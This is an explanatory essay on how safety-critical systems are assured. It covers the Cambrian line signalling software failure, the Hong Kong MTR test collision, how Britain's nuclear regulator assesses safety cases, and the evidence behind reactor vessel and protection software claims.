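Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested a stretch of track that it had already given up, and the radio block centre restarted. The Operation thread had failed, so no restrictions reached the radio block centre. The screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as in force, and the button to resume service became available as usual. The threads on either side of Operation had alarms for failures of outside data links, but those links were working, and nothing monitored Operation itself.

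The next morning, three trains travelled the line without any driver reporting the missing restrictions. A fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the cab display. No accident resulted. RAIB thinks a corrupted database entry probably stopped the thread, but could not confirm this because staff deleted the database and overwrote the event logs while restoring the service.

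By then the system had been in full service for six and a half years and, at 10 to 12 restarts a year, had restarted roughly 70 times. Even if the restrictions had reloaded correctly every time, the rule of three would have supported only a claim that reloading fails less than about once in 23 restarts. Almost all of the confidence in level 4 had to come from the design, and therefore from the people who reviewed it.

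### The finding that the assessor closed

GEST never had a generic product safety case. Ansaldo had adapted it from software for a Spanish high-speed line and was preparing the Welsh version at the same time as one for a high-speed line in eastern France. The Cambrian safety argument was based on the French version. It included a statement that the French version met its safety requirements at level 2 and an analysis of what was different about Wales. It left out the fact that the French design was unfinished and might change.

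Lloyd's Register Rail raised a category 1 finding, its most serious grade, because it had seen no report of a full independent safety assessment of "the correct GEST LGVEE baseline" (LGVEE is the French line). It asked Ansaldo for a copy of the report.

Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because its French client, the national railway SNCF, had not required one. It sent a record of SNCF's comments on an Ansaldo document about the safety of the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST, and the French project had closed all of them. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded from SNCF's review that the baseline had received an independent assessment with no significant issues outstanding, and closed the finding.

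Lloyd's Register Rail had asked for a full assessment of one product, but the substitute it received was a client's comments on a document about an entire system. It had also asked about a specific baseline, and the French baseline was still changing.

After SNCF's review, but before the French system entered service, engineers changed the French radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in permanent memory and manage them to level 4. They did this because the GEST terminals on the French line belonged to track maintenance staff, who would otherwise have had to check the restrictions and unlock the system for the signallers after each restart. The change also removed the danger, although nobody had found the flaw. The Welsh system kept the old design. Ansaldo could have changed it later but thought this unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

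A stricter rule about reuse might have helped. Under Regulation 402/2013, a project that justifies a risk by comparison with another system must show that the other system has already proved acceptably safe in use. The French GEST could not have met that condition because it had not yet entered service.

RAIB says Lloyd's Register Rail could instead have asked Ansaldo for further justification or reported the matter to Network Rail's panel. Either would have made the departure from the normal process more visible, and RAIB thinks the panel might then have demanded more assurance about the design. RAIB also concludes that a rigorous generic product safety case, had one existed, would probably have exposed the weaknesses in the software. Hitachi has since argued that nobody could have written one, because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB still judged the existing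 documents an inadequate substitute because they did not identify how dependable the storage and automatic reloading of restrictions had to be.

The assessor did not mention threads or screens in the finding, and there is no sign that the assessor suspected the actual flaw. But the finding was probably the best chance of catching the flaw before the system entered service, because a proper answer would have required someone to analyse how GEST could fail.

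Others missed it too, for different reasons. Ansaldo's hazard log included a requirement that the screen always match the radio block centre, but the test meant to confirm this did not cover software failure. No requirement stated that the upload and the display needed separate data paths, so the programmers in Spain, who worked from specifications written in France, probably never knew. Network Rail reviewed the documents without spotting the omission, and it did not ask the assessor or its own review groups to assess GEST's requirements critically. Another body checked the project against European interoperability rules, but those rules did not cover GEST, so that body had no duty to examine it in detail.

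Simon French, then chief inspector at RAIB, described digital systems as collections of "black boxes". He said it can be hard to know how each one works or might fail, particularly when a project buys it off the shelf or takes it from another application.

RAIB made five recommendations. The first asked Network Rail to write a mandatory procedure setting out what it must do as a buyer of safety-critical software, including when it relies on a system somebody else has accepted. Two more asked Network Rail to improve how it learns from software failures and to preserve the data needed to investigate them. The other two asked Hitachi to review its safety processes and to fix the reloading of restrictions.

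None of the five recommendations was addressed to the assessor, whose successor firm, Ricardo, had already revised its methods while seeking accreditation. Ricardo told RAIB that it now checks more systematically that projects write down their assumptions and have evidence for every safety requirement. RAIB did remind assessors in general to take extra care when a safety argument relies on an earlier project that did not follow EN 50126, and to make sure that the earlier use was comparable. It also reminded them to find out what another reviewer examined, and how thoroughly, before accepting that reviewer's conclusions.

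The repair took several years. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator, records that Network Rail had been using a version with permanent memory since May 2022, and that tests had shown the 2017 failure could no longer occur. The claim for the software's overall integrity rests on compliance with the EN standards, which a certification body assessed and a Network Rail panel reviewed. Testing was not a significant part of that claim. The original system was also supposed to follow those standards, so the claim depends on how well the certification body and the panel checked compliance.

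### The Tsuen Wan Line

In Hong Kong, the assessor objected to the software and did not withdraw the objection. At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station while the metro operator, MTR, was rehearsing with a new signalling system outside passenger hours. One train, entering the station at 19 km/h, struck another that was leaving at 31 km/h over the same crossover. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. The government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) investigated and published its conclusions in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

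The system came from a joint venture between Alstom and Thales. Most such systems have a main computer to keep trains apart and a second that holds identical data and can take over at once. This one had a third computer, in case the first two failed together. To prevent bad data from disabling all three, the designers did not copy all the data to the third computer. It had to rebuild some of the data when it took over.

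The missing data included the "conflict zones", places such as crossovers where the system must not admit two trains at once. A programming error in a July 2017 software change stopped the third computer, which was meant to protect against common-cause failure, from rebuilding this data. When that computer took control during the rehearsal, it had no record of a conflict zone at the crossover, so it let both trains in.

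MTR's independent safety assessor, the consultancy Arthur D. Little, had already warned MTR in October 2018 that weaknesses in the arrangements for assuring the system's safety could lead to an unsafe event. On 6 February 2019 it told MTR that it did not believe the system fully complied with international standards, or that the supplier's development process was adequate for something so complex. It repeated its concerns on 5 March. Engineers had continued to find potentially unsafe anomalies in the core software after it received its safety certificate. The assessor took these as a sign of weaknesses in the underlying process, and considered the resulting likelihood of an unsafe event unacceptably high.

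MTR acted on the warnings. The project ran extra software checks between October and February, and most were complete by 1 March, but they did not find the error. After workshops with the assessor and the supplier from 19 to 25 February, MTR postponed the start of passenger service by six months, to the last quarter of 2019. The supplier planned to issue a new version of the software in May.

The rehearsals continued on the old version. MTR had begun them on 16 February, and six of the nine took place after the workshops had ended. The last involved 34 trains and simulated a rush-hour failure of the first two computers. Nobody had fully simulated conflicting train routes under that failure, either at the factory or on the track. After the crash, investigators ran the same software on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and it allowed the same collision.

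The warnings did not concern the fault that caused the crash. Nobody knew about that fault until afterwards, and the planned May version would not have corrected it. An independent audit of the software, due in February, was running late. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error if it had finished on time, though its own consultants were doubtful. They also found no clear advice that would have led MTR to suspend the rehearsals while it waited for the new software. Roderick Smith, one of the outside experts, noted that nobody had told the project's leaders that further testing would be unacceptably risky.

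The assessor correctly judged that the development process was likely to leave dangerous errors in the software, but did not predict the collision itself. MTR took this judgment as a reason to keep passengers away, but not to keep trains apart during tests. That distinction is hard to defend, because the rehearsals relied on the same software to protect the drivers and other staff on board.

The assessor's remit partly explains this, because it covered safety before passenger service but not whether the system was ready for testing with one train or many. TPD System Asia, a railway safety consultancy that advised the investigators, criticised this limit. It also found that poor communication had led people to mistake a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the rehearsals, despite restrictions in the safety case and certificate. MTR had not told the government about the assessor's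 latest views. The consultancy listed the unresolved warnings as a contributing factor in the accident.

Tsang reports in *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash* that MTR attributed the accident to three mistakes Thales made when implementing the 2017 change. The government's EMSD agreed about the programming error but added that MTR should avoid relying too heavily on its contractor, especially for a non-standard design.

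MTR agreed to extend the assessor's work to the safety certification of train tests on the track. It also agreed to set up a joint safety committee with the contractor to manage these tests, taking the assessor's opinions into account. According to Railway Technology, MTR later resumed signalling tests on another route, the Tuen Ma Line, only after the contractor had reviewed the system and a safety assessor had evaluated it.

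## How nuclear inspectors assess a safety case

In Hong Kong, the assessor could warn MTR but had no power to stop the test trains. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can hold up a project until the operator produces a better safety case.

### The licence and its stages

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a licence. ONR attaches standard conditions to each licence. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case, and condition 14 requires sound arrangements for producing and checking safety cases. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews, which ONR expects at least every ten years unless the operator can justify a longer gap.

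The law mostly sets goals, above all the duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and leaves the operator to choose how to meet them. The operator, as licence holder, remains responsible even if contractors designed the plant and wrote the documents. Inspectors can explain what the law requires and what good practice looks like, but the operator must decide what to do.

Inspectors judge whether a case is adequate using ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which was revised in 2020 and is due for replacement. The principles are mostly guidance, and an operator may take a different approach if it can show that the result is as safe.

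ONR controls a project in stages because it wants to see how the operator will control each hazard before that hazard exists. ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, describes what a safety case typically has to do at each stage.

| Stage | What the safety case should show |
|---|---|
| Early design | The main hazards, the approach to controlling them, and good reason to think the plant can be safe |
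| Before construction | The detailed design meets its safety objectives |
| Before operation | The plant, as engineers actually built it, meets its safety criteria and is ready for commissioning |
| Operation | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and the operating limits, maintenance and training will keep them there |
| After operation | The remaining hazards stay under control while staff remove fuel and dismantle the plant |

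An early safety case consists mostly of intentions, which the operator must replace with evidence as the project advances. For example, ONR wants confidence in the building layout before construction begins, because a bad layout may make safe operation impossible.

An operator may carry an unresolved issue into the next stage if it can justify doing so and has a plan to resolve it. This flexibility is necessary because some evidence comes only from the finished plant. It is also a weakness of staged permission, because postponed issues become more expensive to fix as more of the plant is built.

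### Reviewers inside the operator

A safety case normally passes through several checks before ONR's inspectors assess it. ONR's *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019), a guide to inspecting how operators produce safety cases, sets out a typical sequence. First, a verifier checks the finished case. Qualified people who took no part in producing it then assess it, a step often called independent nuclear safety assessment (INSA). Finally, the operator's nuclear safety committee considers it.

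The internal assessors should judge the earlier checks as well as the technical content. If they find a serious error, they need to ask how the author and the verifier both let it through. Otherwise the operator will correct one document and repeat the mistake in the next, where the assessors may not notice it.

Like safety equipment, these layers of review can suffer common-cause failures. The guide's examples of causes include too few staff, a tight schedule, commercial pressure and badly chosen incentives. For instance, a manager's bonus for finishing on time can weaken the writing, checking and independent assessment of a safety case all at once.

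Heavy reliance on the last two layers of review, the internal assessors and the committee, suggests that the earlier layers are not working. Inspectors therefore read committee minutes and samples of the internal assessors' reports to see how many serious problems surfaced late. The count is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how careful the authors were and on how diligent and willing to object the reviewers were, so inspectors also have to look at what the objections were.

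Operators often approve each document separately without anyone checking that the whole case fits together and that plant staff can use it. ONR's assessors often find such problems, which the operator should have caught. The guide also cites the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The Ministry of Defence seemed to have a robust process for the Nimrod's safety case, including independent assessment, but the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

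ONR usually waits until the operator has completed its own checks before starting its assessment. If time is short, it may start while those checks are under way, but it must base its final judgement on the version the operator approved.

### Listing expectations before reading

An inspector first has to work out why ONR needs the assessment, what it should cover and whether they are qualified to do it. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) then advises the inspector to decide what a good submission would contain before reading much of the actual one. The inspector should base this on the law, knowledge of the type of plant, and "relevant good practice", meaning practices that ONR has already judged good enough to meet the relevant requirement.

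Suppose an operator wants to pack spent fuel more tightly into a cooling pool. An inspector might expect the safety case to cover a loss of cooling, a leak, an earthquake, a chain reaction in the closely packed fuel, and a heavy container falling from the crane. The submission has excellent calculations for the first four hazards but nothing about the crane.

If a safety case omits the crane, someone who starts at page one could check every calculation, find them all correct and recommend approval. An inspector with a list of what the case should cover will notice the gap as soon as they look for the crane.

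According to Dallas, the most serious shortcomings in a submission are often omissions. Making the list independently also reveals unwritten assumptions. For example, a submission might leave out the crane because everybody at the plant knows that it never passes over the fuel. The inspector can then ask whether a physical stop or only a rule prevents this, and what happens during maintenance. Dallas recommends revisiting the list from time to time, because inspectors' expectations change as they learn more about the plant.

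The early submissions for the Rolls-Royce SMR, a small reactor design, had a gap of this sort. According to ONR, the fault analysis mainly covered a reactor running at power and was less developed for the fuel route, which includes the spent fuel pool. Faults there could also have significant radiological consequences. An inspector who began by listing every place on the site that holds fuel would have good reason to ask about the fuel route.

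The method depends on the inspector's ability to imagine what could go wrong. Good practice comes from existing plants, and Dallas calls it just a starting point when circumstances differ from those in which it developed. With a new type of reactor, the inspector and the designers may have studied the same literature and may overlook the same fault. Separate programming teams have similarly tended to make errors in the same places.

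Using inspectors from several specialisms helps, but it also creates gaps. The structural and mechanical specialists, for example, may each assume that the other is assessing the crane. Dallas asks inspectors to agree at the start who will cover the areas where their subjects meet.

### Sampling and the deep thin slice

Inspectors can seldom read a whole submission. They review the top-level claims and arguments broadly, then sample mostly from areas that are highly significant for safety, novel or uncertain. They may also take a few samples from less important areas.

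Dallas particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector picks a narrow topic and traces it through the references to the original evidence. In the pool example, the safety case might claim that staff would have two days to restore cooling before the water boiled. The main report cites a summary, the summary cites a calculation, and the calculation takes the fuel's heat output from a table. The table is for fuel that has cooled for a year. Under the new plan, staff will move fuel into the pool's tighter racks after three months, when it still gives off much more heat.

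The inspector has found one wrong number, but it is wrong because nobody rechecked the old references when the plan changed, and the same oversight probably affects other calculations. Inspecting a narrow slice of the safety case can therefore expose a general weakness. Dallas tells inspectors to assume that a weakness is unlikely to be an isolated case and to take more samples, checking them only for that weakness.

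When time is short, inspectors should take fewer samples but examine each as deeply as usual. An operator's deadline may affect which assessment ONR does first, but it should not affect the scope or depth. For most inspections of a plant, Dallas thinks three or four samples are enough, provided the inspector chooses them. If the operator has to choose the samples, the inspector must make sure the operator cannot pick the flattering ones.

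An inspector who samples only a few documents will probably find a weakness that is common in an organisation's work but can easily miss a rare one. If a weakness affects half of the documents and the inspector picks four at random, the chance of missing it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it affects a fifth of the documents, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If it affects one in ten, the inspector would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

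Inspectors sample the most dangerous and least familiar parts rather than choosing at random, which makes them more likely to find an error where it would matter most. A clean set of samples therefore gives less assurance about the parts that nobody thought important. On the Cambrian lines, the terminal that handled temporary speed restrictions was one small part of a large signalling system. If an assessor had taken the single claim that the signaller's screen matched the restrictions in force and traced it down to the software, they might have found the shared thread before the system opened.

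### Comparing paper with plant

A safety case may describe the plant that the designers intended or that the managers believe they have. The real plant can differ, so inspectors visit it, preferably to check a specific claim. At the fuel pool, an inspector might ask staff to show that the crane's physical stop works, look up the date of its last test, and ask the crane drivers whether they ever override it. If staff are not following the procedures that the safety case relies on, the site inspector decides whether to take enforcement action.

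Much of the exchange between inspectors and operators takes place in meetings, where an engineer may answer a question and expect the inspector to take their word for it. If the answer matters to the judgement, the inspector should ask for the documents behind it. When there are none, Dallas allows the inspector to accept a spoken assurance if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The safety case would stand without it.
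- It is too simple for either side to misunderstand.
- It is a matter of fact and does not depend on the speaker's opinion.
- The speaker is competent, well informed and authorised to give it, and is not repeating what somebody else said.
- ONR has already established the point in earlier work.

Requiring only one of the five is rather lenient, because an experienced engineer can be competent and authorised and still be wrong. The important safeguard is a separate rule that the operator must supply further evidence on any matter central to the case, if necessary by repeating the unrecorded work and documenting it.

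The inspector also records who gave the assurance. This makes it traceable, and people tend to speak more carefully when their name will be on the record.

The rule about central matters would have required the assessor on the Cambrian lines to keep asking for the missing assessment instead of accepting a substitute.

### Judging and rating the case

The inspector decides whether the submission is adequate, usually by comparing it with relevant good practice. The inspector's report has to state explicitly how far the submission meets that practice, and a general remark that it meets the intent of the principles is not enough.

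An inspector may have to defend the decision in court or at an inquiry after an accident, perhaps many years later. The test is whether a reasonable person with the right qualifications and experience would have carried out the same assessment. Dallas therefore puts great weight on written records, because even a sound decision may be impossible to defend without them. The test examines how the inspector reached the judgement, so an inspector can pass it and still have approved a dangerous plant. Without a record of failures, it is hard to think of a better test that anyone could apply at the time.

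For formal permission decisions, ONR also rates the submission green, amber or red. Green means the submission generally meets good practice, with minor shortfalls at most. Amber means a significant shortfall, and inspectors should consider withholding permission. Red means a major failure, and they should withhold permission. If the operator submitted the case to justify keeping a plant running, a red rating should lead ONR to order a shutdown.

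ONR rates the submission as it first formally arrived, even if the operator later improved it at the inspectors' request. ONR may therefore permit an operation after extensive corrections and still record a significant shortfall. This rule is sensible, because an operator that could earn a green rating with a corrected case would have less reason to find its own errors first. It also directs ONR's attention to the internal assessors and the committee that let the weak version through.

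### The UK HPR1000 assessment

ONR can also assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or applied for a licence. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary, though the government expects designers to go through it. One of its purposes is to identify necessary design changes before construction begins.

The UK HPR1000 is a pressurised water reactor that China General Nuclear and its French partner EDF proposed for Bradwell in Essex. Its assessment ran from January 2017 to 7 February 2022, according to UK HPR1000's *The GDA process*. The figures below come from ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022).

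| Part of the assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialist inspectors on the final step | More than 40 |
| Technical meetings | More than 900 |
| Submissions during the final step | More than 3,400 |
| Queries asking for clarification or more information | 1,681 |
| Observations of a possible shortfall that needed new work | 56 |
| Design modifications arising from the assessment | 95 |
| Matters left for the future operator | 243 |

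During the 23-month final step, the inspectors received about 150 submissions a month, so they could only sample them. Outside specialists helped them under 26 contracts worth about £9.3 million.

ONR concluded that the companies had dealt adequately with all 56 observations. The 95 modifications show that the assessment affected the design, but the companies identified them themselves during the work, so they are not a count of errors that inspectors caught. ONR's mechanical engineering assessment mentions better designs for the fuel-handling equipment and the spent fuel pool crane.

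ONR calls the 243 remaining matters "Assessment Findings". It leaves them for a future licence holder to resolve during detailed design or once it has a site, and its favourable conclusion depends on their being resolved. Approval of a design does not guarantee permission to build it.

An earlier assessment, of the EPR reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C, better shows what such a review can catch. The original design had several control and safety systems meant to back one another up. But according to ONR (2024), they all ran on software, were closely connected, and used two technologies that originally came from the same company. A single hidden bug might have disabled the main protection and its backup together. Regulators in other countries reached similar views about the EPR designs they received.

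EDF and its partner AREVA proposed 82 design changes during that assessment, including improvements to the control systems. The project's developer later said it had made 7,000 changes to meet British regulations. ONR could not identify them all, but thought that few of the later ones concerned both nuclear safety and its own regulation. ONR had an interest in this conclusion because it was reviewing its own influence, but it accepted that the changes from the assessment had taken more effort than the companies expected.

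A single observation can take more than a year to close. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-011* (2026) records that one issued to Rolls-Royce SMR, about how its designers considered ordinary workplace risks, was open from 19 June 2025 to 6 August 2026. ONR expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026.

To speed up future assessments, the British regulators introduced a two-year target, stricter entry conditions and a policy on using foreign regulators' assessments in May 2026, according to LNB News' *ONR, EA and NRW streamline new reactor approvals* (2026). Two years is less than half the time the UK HPR1000 assessment took. Stricter entry conditions may save time by keeping out unfinished designs. Using a foreign assessment can also save time, but the inspector then has to find out what the other regulator examined and how thoroughly, which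 is the lesson RAIB drew from the Cambrian failure.

### The 2026 principles

ONR began a full revision of the Safety Assessment Principles in 2025. It planned to publish the new version in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025), but instead issued a draft for consultation that July. The consultation closed on 18 September. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target for publishing the final version, which had not appeared by the start of that month.

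Under ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*, operators should identify what they are uncertain about and compensate with enough conservatism, meaning deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, if engineers don't know exactly how much heat the fuel in a pool gives off, they should use a figure near the top of the plausible range.

It also suggests looking at the combined effect of several such assumptions. If three steps in a calculation each double the estimated risk, the answer comes out eight times too high. That can make a minor fault look like the worst on the site and draw money away from a more dangerous one. Conservatism also covers only the uncertainties that somebody has recognised, so a margin on the heat calculation would not make up for forgetting the crane.

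The draft asks the owner of a safety case to make sure that any input generated by artificial intelligence (AI) suits its purpose, and to tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR's June guide already asks operators to be open about where and how they have used AI, including to draft text, build arguments and analyse safety. Both call for "appropriate oversight" by the operator, without specifying how much is appropriate. An inspector can at least use these disclosures to see where a deep thin slice might be worthwhile. ONR itself used AI, under human oversight, to help draft the principles, according to its consultation document (ONR, 2026).

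The draft also changes when inspectors should stop asking for improvements. ONR regards a risk above the "basic safety level" as unacceptable. Inspectors should not seek further improvements once the risk is below a second, lower level, now renamed the "regulatory focus level". These levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year for an individual's risk of dying in a nuclear accident. They are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year for accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more.

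Some of the lower levels for radiation dose have risen. The level for people outside the site during normal operation rose from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the level for employees who do not work directly with radiation rose from 0.1 to 0.5. ONR considers these doses too small to justify its attention. It plans to update the risk levels again after a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk reports.

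Stopping at a fixed level of risk lets inspectors spend their time on larger risks. For rare accidents, however, it relies on very small risk estimates that operating experience cannot confirm. The draft partly addresses this by requiring inspectors to check that the estimate is credible and examine the arguments behind it. The operator's legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable has no such cut-off.

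None of the newer documents replaces the working method that Dallas describes, and ONR scheduled the next major review of that guide for November 2027. The June guide merges two older ones and, apart from its text on AI, does not fundamentally change the standards for safety cases. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, a deputy director, says the aim is to return safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for operators. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a further policy, which stresses that relevant good practice is a regulator's concept that the law does not prescribe.

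The revision could still affect how inspectors draw up their expectations. To make the principles shorter and more flexible, ONR has removed the expectations for specific hazards and the principles on graphite, which is used in the cores of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors. Having fewer details should make it easier to assess unusual designs fairly. But inspectors have used those details as prompts, and will now have to find those prompts in the supporting technical guides or rely on experience.

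### The American approach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally worked from more detailed rules than the British requirement that operators do what is reasonably practicable. Its regulations often specify what a design must achieve. For example, a long-standing rule for conventional reactors limits the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) after a loss of coolant. NRC staff review an application chapter by chapter, using the criteria in the agency's Standard Review Plan to decide whether each part is acceptable. An applicant may propose another method but has to explain how it satisfies the regulations.

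An American reviewer therefore starts with much of the list of topics and criteria that a British inspector has to write. This makes reviews more consistent and makes it hard for an applicant to hide the omission of a standard topic. But the list reflects the reactors it was written for. A design with a different coolant or fuel may meet criteria that have little to do with its real dangers, and the list may omit some of those dangers.

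More detailed rules are not necessarily stricter. In its review of the EPR, ONR found that Britain required extra tests on components whose failure would be catastrophic, such as the reactor pressure vessel, while the American and French regulators had requirements that Britain did not.

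## Nuclear claims that a failure will almost never happen

Britain requires extra tests on the reactor pressure vessel because nothing else at the plant could make up for its failure. The vessel is the thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water. If it burst, the water would escape, and the operator could not count on the safety systems to keep the core cool.

The operator therefore has to convince inspectors that the vessel will not burst. British engineers call this an "incredibility of failure" or "highest reliability" claim. Operators make a similar but less extreme claim about the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Neither testing nor operating history can settle such claims, so inspectors have to judge whether several weaker kinds of evidence are strong enough together.

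### What an incredibility claim has to show

ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more is one in 100,000 years. A burst vessel could release up to about 100 times as much radioactive material as that limit assumes, so ONR's *Integrity of Metal Structures, Systems and Components* (2020), a guide for inspectors, suggests looking for a frequency 100 times lower, or one burst in 10 million years.

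*The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) uses the same threshold. It reports the findings of TAGSI, a British advisory group on the structural integrity of nuclear plant, and puts the demonstrated failure rate of conventional pressure vessels at 1 in 100,000 per year. The failure rate of a nuclear vessel has to be a hundred times lower.

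Operating history cannot show such an improvement. The world's water-cooled reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2015. Even if no vessel had burst in that time, the rule of three would support only a claim of less than one burst in 5,000 reactor-years. A claim of less than one in 10 million would require 30 million reactor-years without a burst.

ONR does not encourage operators to make these claims. It expects them only where a failure would have unacceptable consequences, or where the operator cannot show that the consequences would be acceptable. An operator may not make one just to avoid working out what a failure would do. The safety case must show that the component is as free of defects as possible and that it could tolerate undetected defects.

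Most nuclear safety relies on physical layers of protection, which a pressure vessel cannot have. Bullough and colleagues instead recommend "conceptual defence in depth", which means making several arguments, called legs, that each rest on a different idea. No leg has to be perfect, but ONR wants enough of them that a shortcoming in one respect could not cause the vessel to fail.

### The legs of the argument

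One leg concerns how engineers designed and made the vessel. The operator shows that they followed a recognised design code, chose steel with a long record, kept the welds few and short, and had an outside body watch the manufacture. This is a reason to expect few flaws, but it cannot show that a particular vessel has none. In 1996, when Sizewell A, an older gas-cooled station, had been running for 30 years, inspections found cracks up to 25 mm deep and 4.4 metres long in boiler shells only 57 mm thick. The cracks had formed during heat treatment in the early 1960s. The station's builders had chosen an unusual steel that needs particular care in welding.

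Inspectors look for flaws in the actual metal, often with ultrasound. For the most critical components, ONR expects the inspection method to pass practical trials first, and the inspectors usually take blind trials on test pieces. A good inspection can show that the metal contains no flaw above a certain size, if the inspectors examine the right places and report what they find. At the Belgian reactor Doel 3, an inspection in 2012 found thousands of flaws in a vessel that had entered service in 1982. Hydrogen had cracked the steel as it cooled during manufacture. The original inspections could detect these flaws, which should have been reported at the time, and nobody has explained why they were not.

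Manufacturers also test a vessel by filling it with water and raising the pressure. A vessel that passes is strong enough at the time of the test. But the test itself may tear the metal at the tip of a crack, the steel may weaken later, and an accident may stress the crack in a more damaging way than the test did. ONR does not have high confidence in arguments that use a pressure test to rule out fracture.

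Fracture analysis calculates how large a crack the vessel could tolerate from the stresses on it and the toughness of its steel. ONR looks for a tolerable crack at least twice the size of any that inspectors might miss, after allowing for growth and ageing. Suppose inspectors can reliably find any crack 10 mm deep, and a crack of that size would grow by at most 2 mm over the vessel's life. The vessel must then tolerate a 24 mm crack at the end of its life, when neutrons from the core have made the steel more brittle. The calculation gives a clear margin, but it depends on the inspectors' claim about what they can find and on the manufacturer's figures for toughness.

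The remaining leg is warning of failure, which argues that a crack might grow through the wall and leak slowly enough for staff to shut the reactor down before anything broke. So far, cracks in the main cooling pipes of water-cooled reactors have leaked before the pipes broke, but those pipes were under normal loads, without the extra stress of an accident. The argument suits thin pipes made of ductile metal, which stretches before it breaks. ONR tells inspectors that they may give the argument little weight for a thick-walled component, and accepts it only as a supporting argument in a highest reliability case.

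A single manufacturing change can weaken several of these legs at once. In 2014, tests for the Flamanville 3 reactor in France used a forging made in the same way as the top and bottom of its pressure vessel. Part of the forging contained about 0.30% carbon, above the specified maximum of 0.22%, and absorbed an average of 52 joules in impact tests that required 80. The manufacturer had used larger ingots than before and a different casting method. This change undermined the claim of proven manufacture and the toughness figures that a fracture analysis would use. It also weakened any argument from leaks, because brittle steel can break without leaking first. The French regulator eventually allowed both parts into use, the bottom with further inspections and the top only temporarily.

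Doel 3 shows the value of having more than one leg in the argument. The inspections during manufacture had failed, but the Belgian regulator later concluded that the vessel could tolerate the flaws and let the reactor restart. However, engineers had to establish that tolerance after the flaws were discovered, while the reactor was shut down.

### Sizewell B's protection software

Protection software has the same problem, with less extreme numbers. Sizewell B, Britain's first civil pressurised water reactor, has two systems that can shut it down in an emergency. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the plan was for a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers to protect against the more likely ones. Each system has four channels and acts when two of them signal a fault. This guards against a broken sensor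 or circuit, but if the channels run the same program, an error in it will affect them all.

Only the more frequent faults need both systems. Suppose, for example, that each system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and that the two fail independently. A fault that occurs once in 10 years would then go unprotected once in 10 million years. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years would go unprotected just as rarely with the primary system alone.

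The claim at issue during licensing was that the primary system's software would fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. To be 99% confident of that from testing alone, engineers would have had to run about 46,000 realistic test demands without a failure. The reactor's regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, refused to let the system operate until the company, Nuclear Electric, had produced an acceptable safety case. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectorate wanted "a robust demonstration of excellence of production", an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards.

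The resulting argument had two legs, excellence of production and independent checking. Excellence of production means that the developers used sound methods and controlled their work carefully. Such methods make errors less likely, but estimating a failure rate from them requires expert judgement. Independent checkers examine the finished product, so they can find errors that remain despite good methods.

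One of the checks was a static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this analysis, which took place after the developers had written the software. Nuclear Electric's engineers also worked to show that the program stored in the system's memory chips matched the source code. Without that step, an analyst could prove the source code correct while the protection system ran slightly different code. Neither check would reveal that the specification failed to cover a dangerous fault. Testing can reveal such an omission if the testers judge the results against what the reactor needs and not just against the specification.

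The experts never agreed on the 1 in 10,000 figure, but the reactor began operating in 1995. The disagreement was easier to accept because the secondary system made misjudging the software less serious for the most likely faults. The reactor still depended on the software for rarer faults.

### The EPR's control and safety systems

In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the EPR reactor's control and safety systems were too closely connected. Control systems run a reactor in normal conditions, and safety systems take over when something goes wrong. The two need to be independent because the fault may be in a control system.

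The designers were counting on several systems not to fail together. The regulators could see from the layout that nobody had good grounds for that assumption, so none of them needed to find a bug. A reviewer can make this kind of objection before there is any finished software to test.

The companies changed the British design by replacing the original computer-based backup with one that does not use computers. EDF Energy's *PCSR*, the pre-construction safety report, describes a backup built on a platform called UNICORN, separate from the TELEPERM XS and SPPA-T2000 platforms used elsewhere. The change brought the EPR closer to the arrangement at Sizewell B. Because the new backup runs no software, a programming error cannot disable it, but a mistake about what it is supposed to do still can.

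### Why a second leg helps less than it seems

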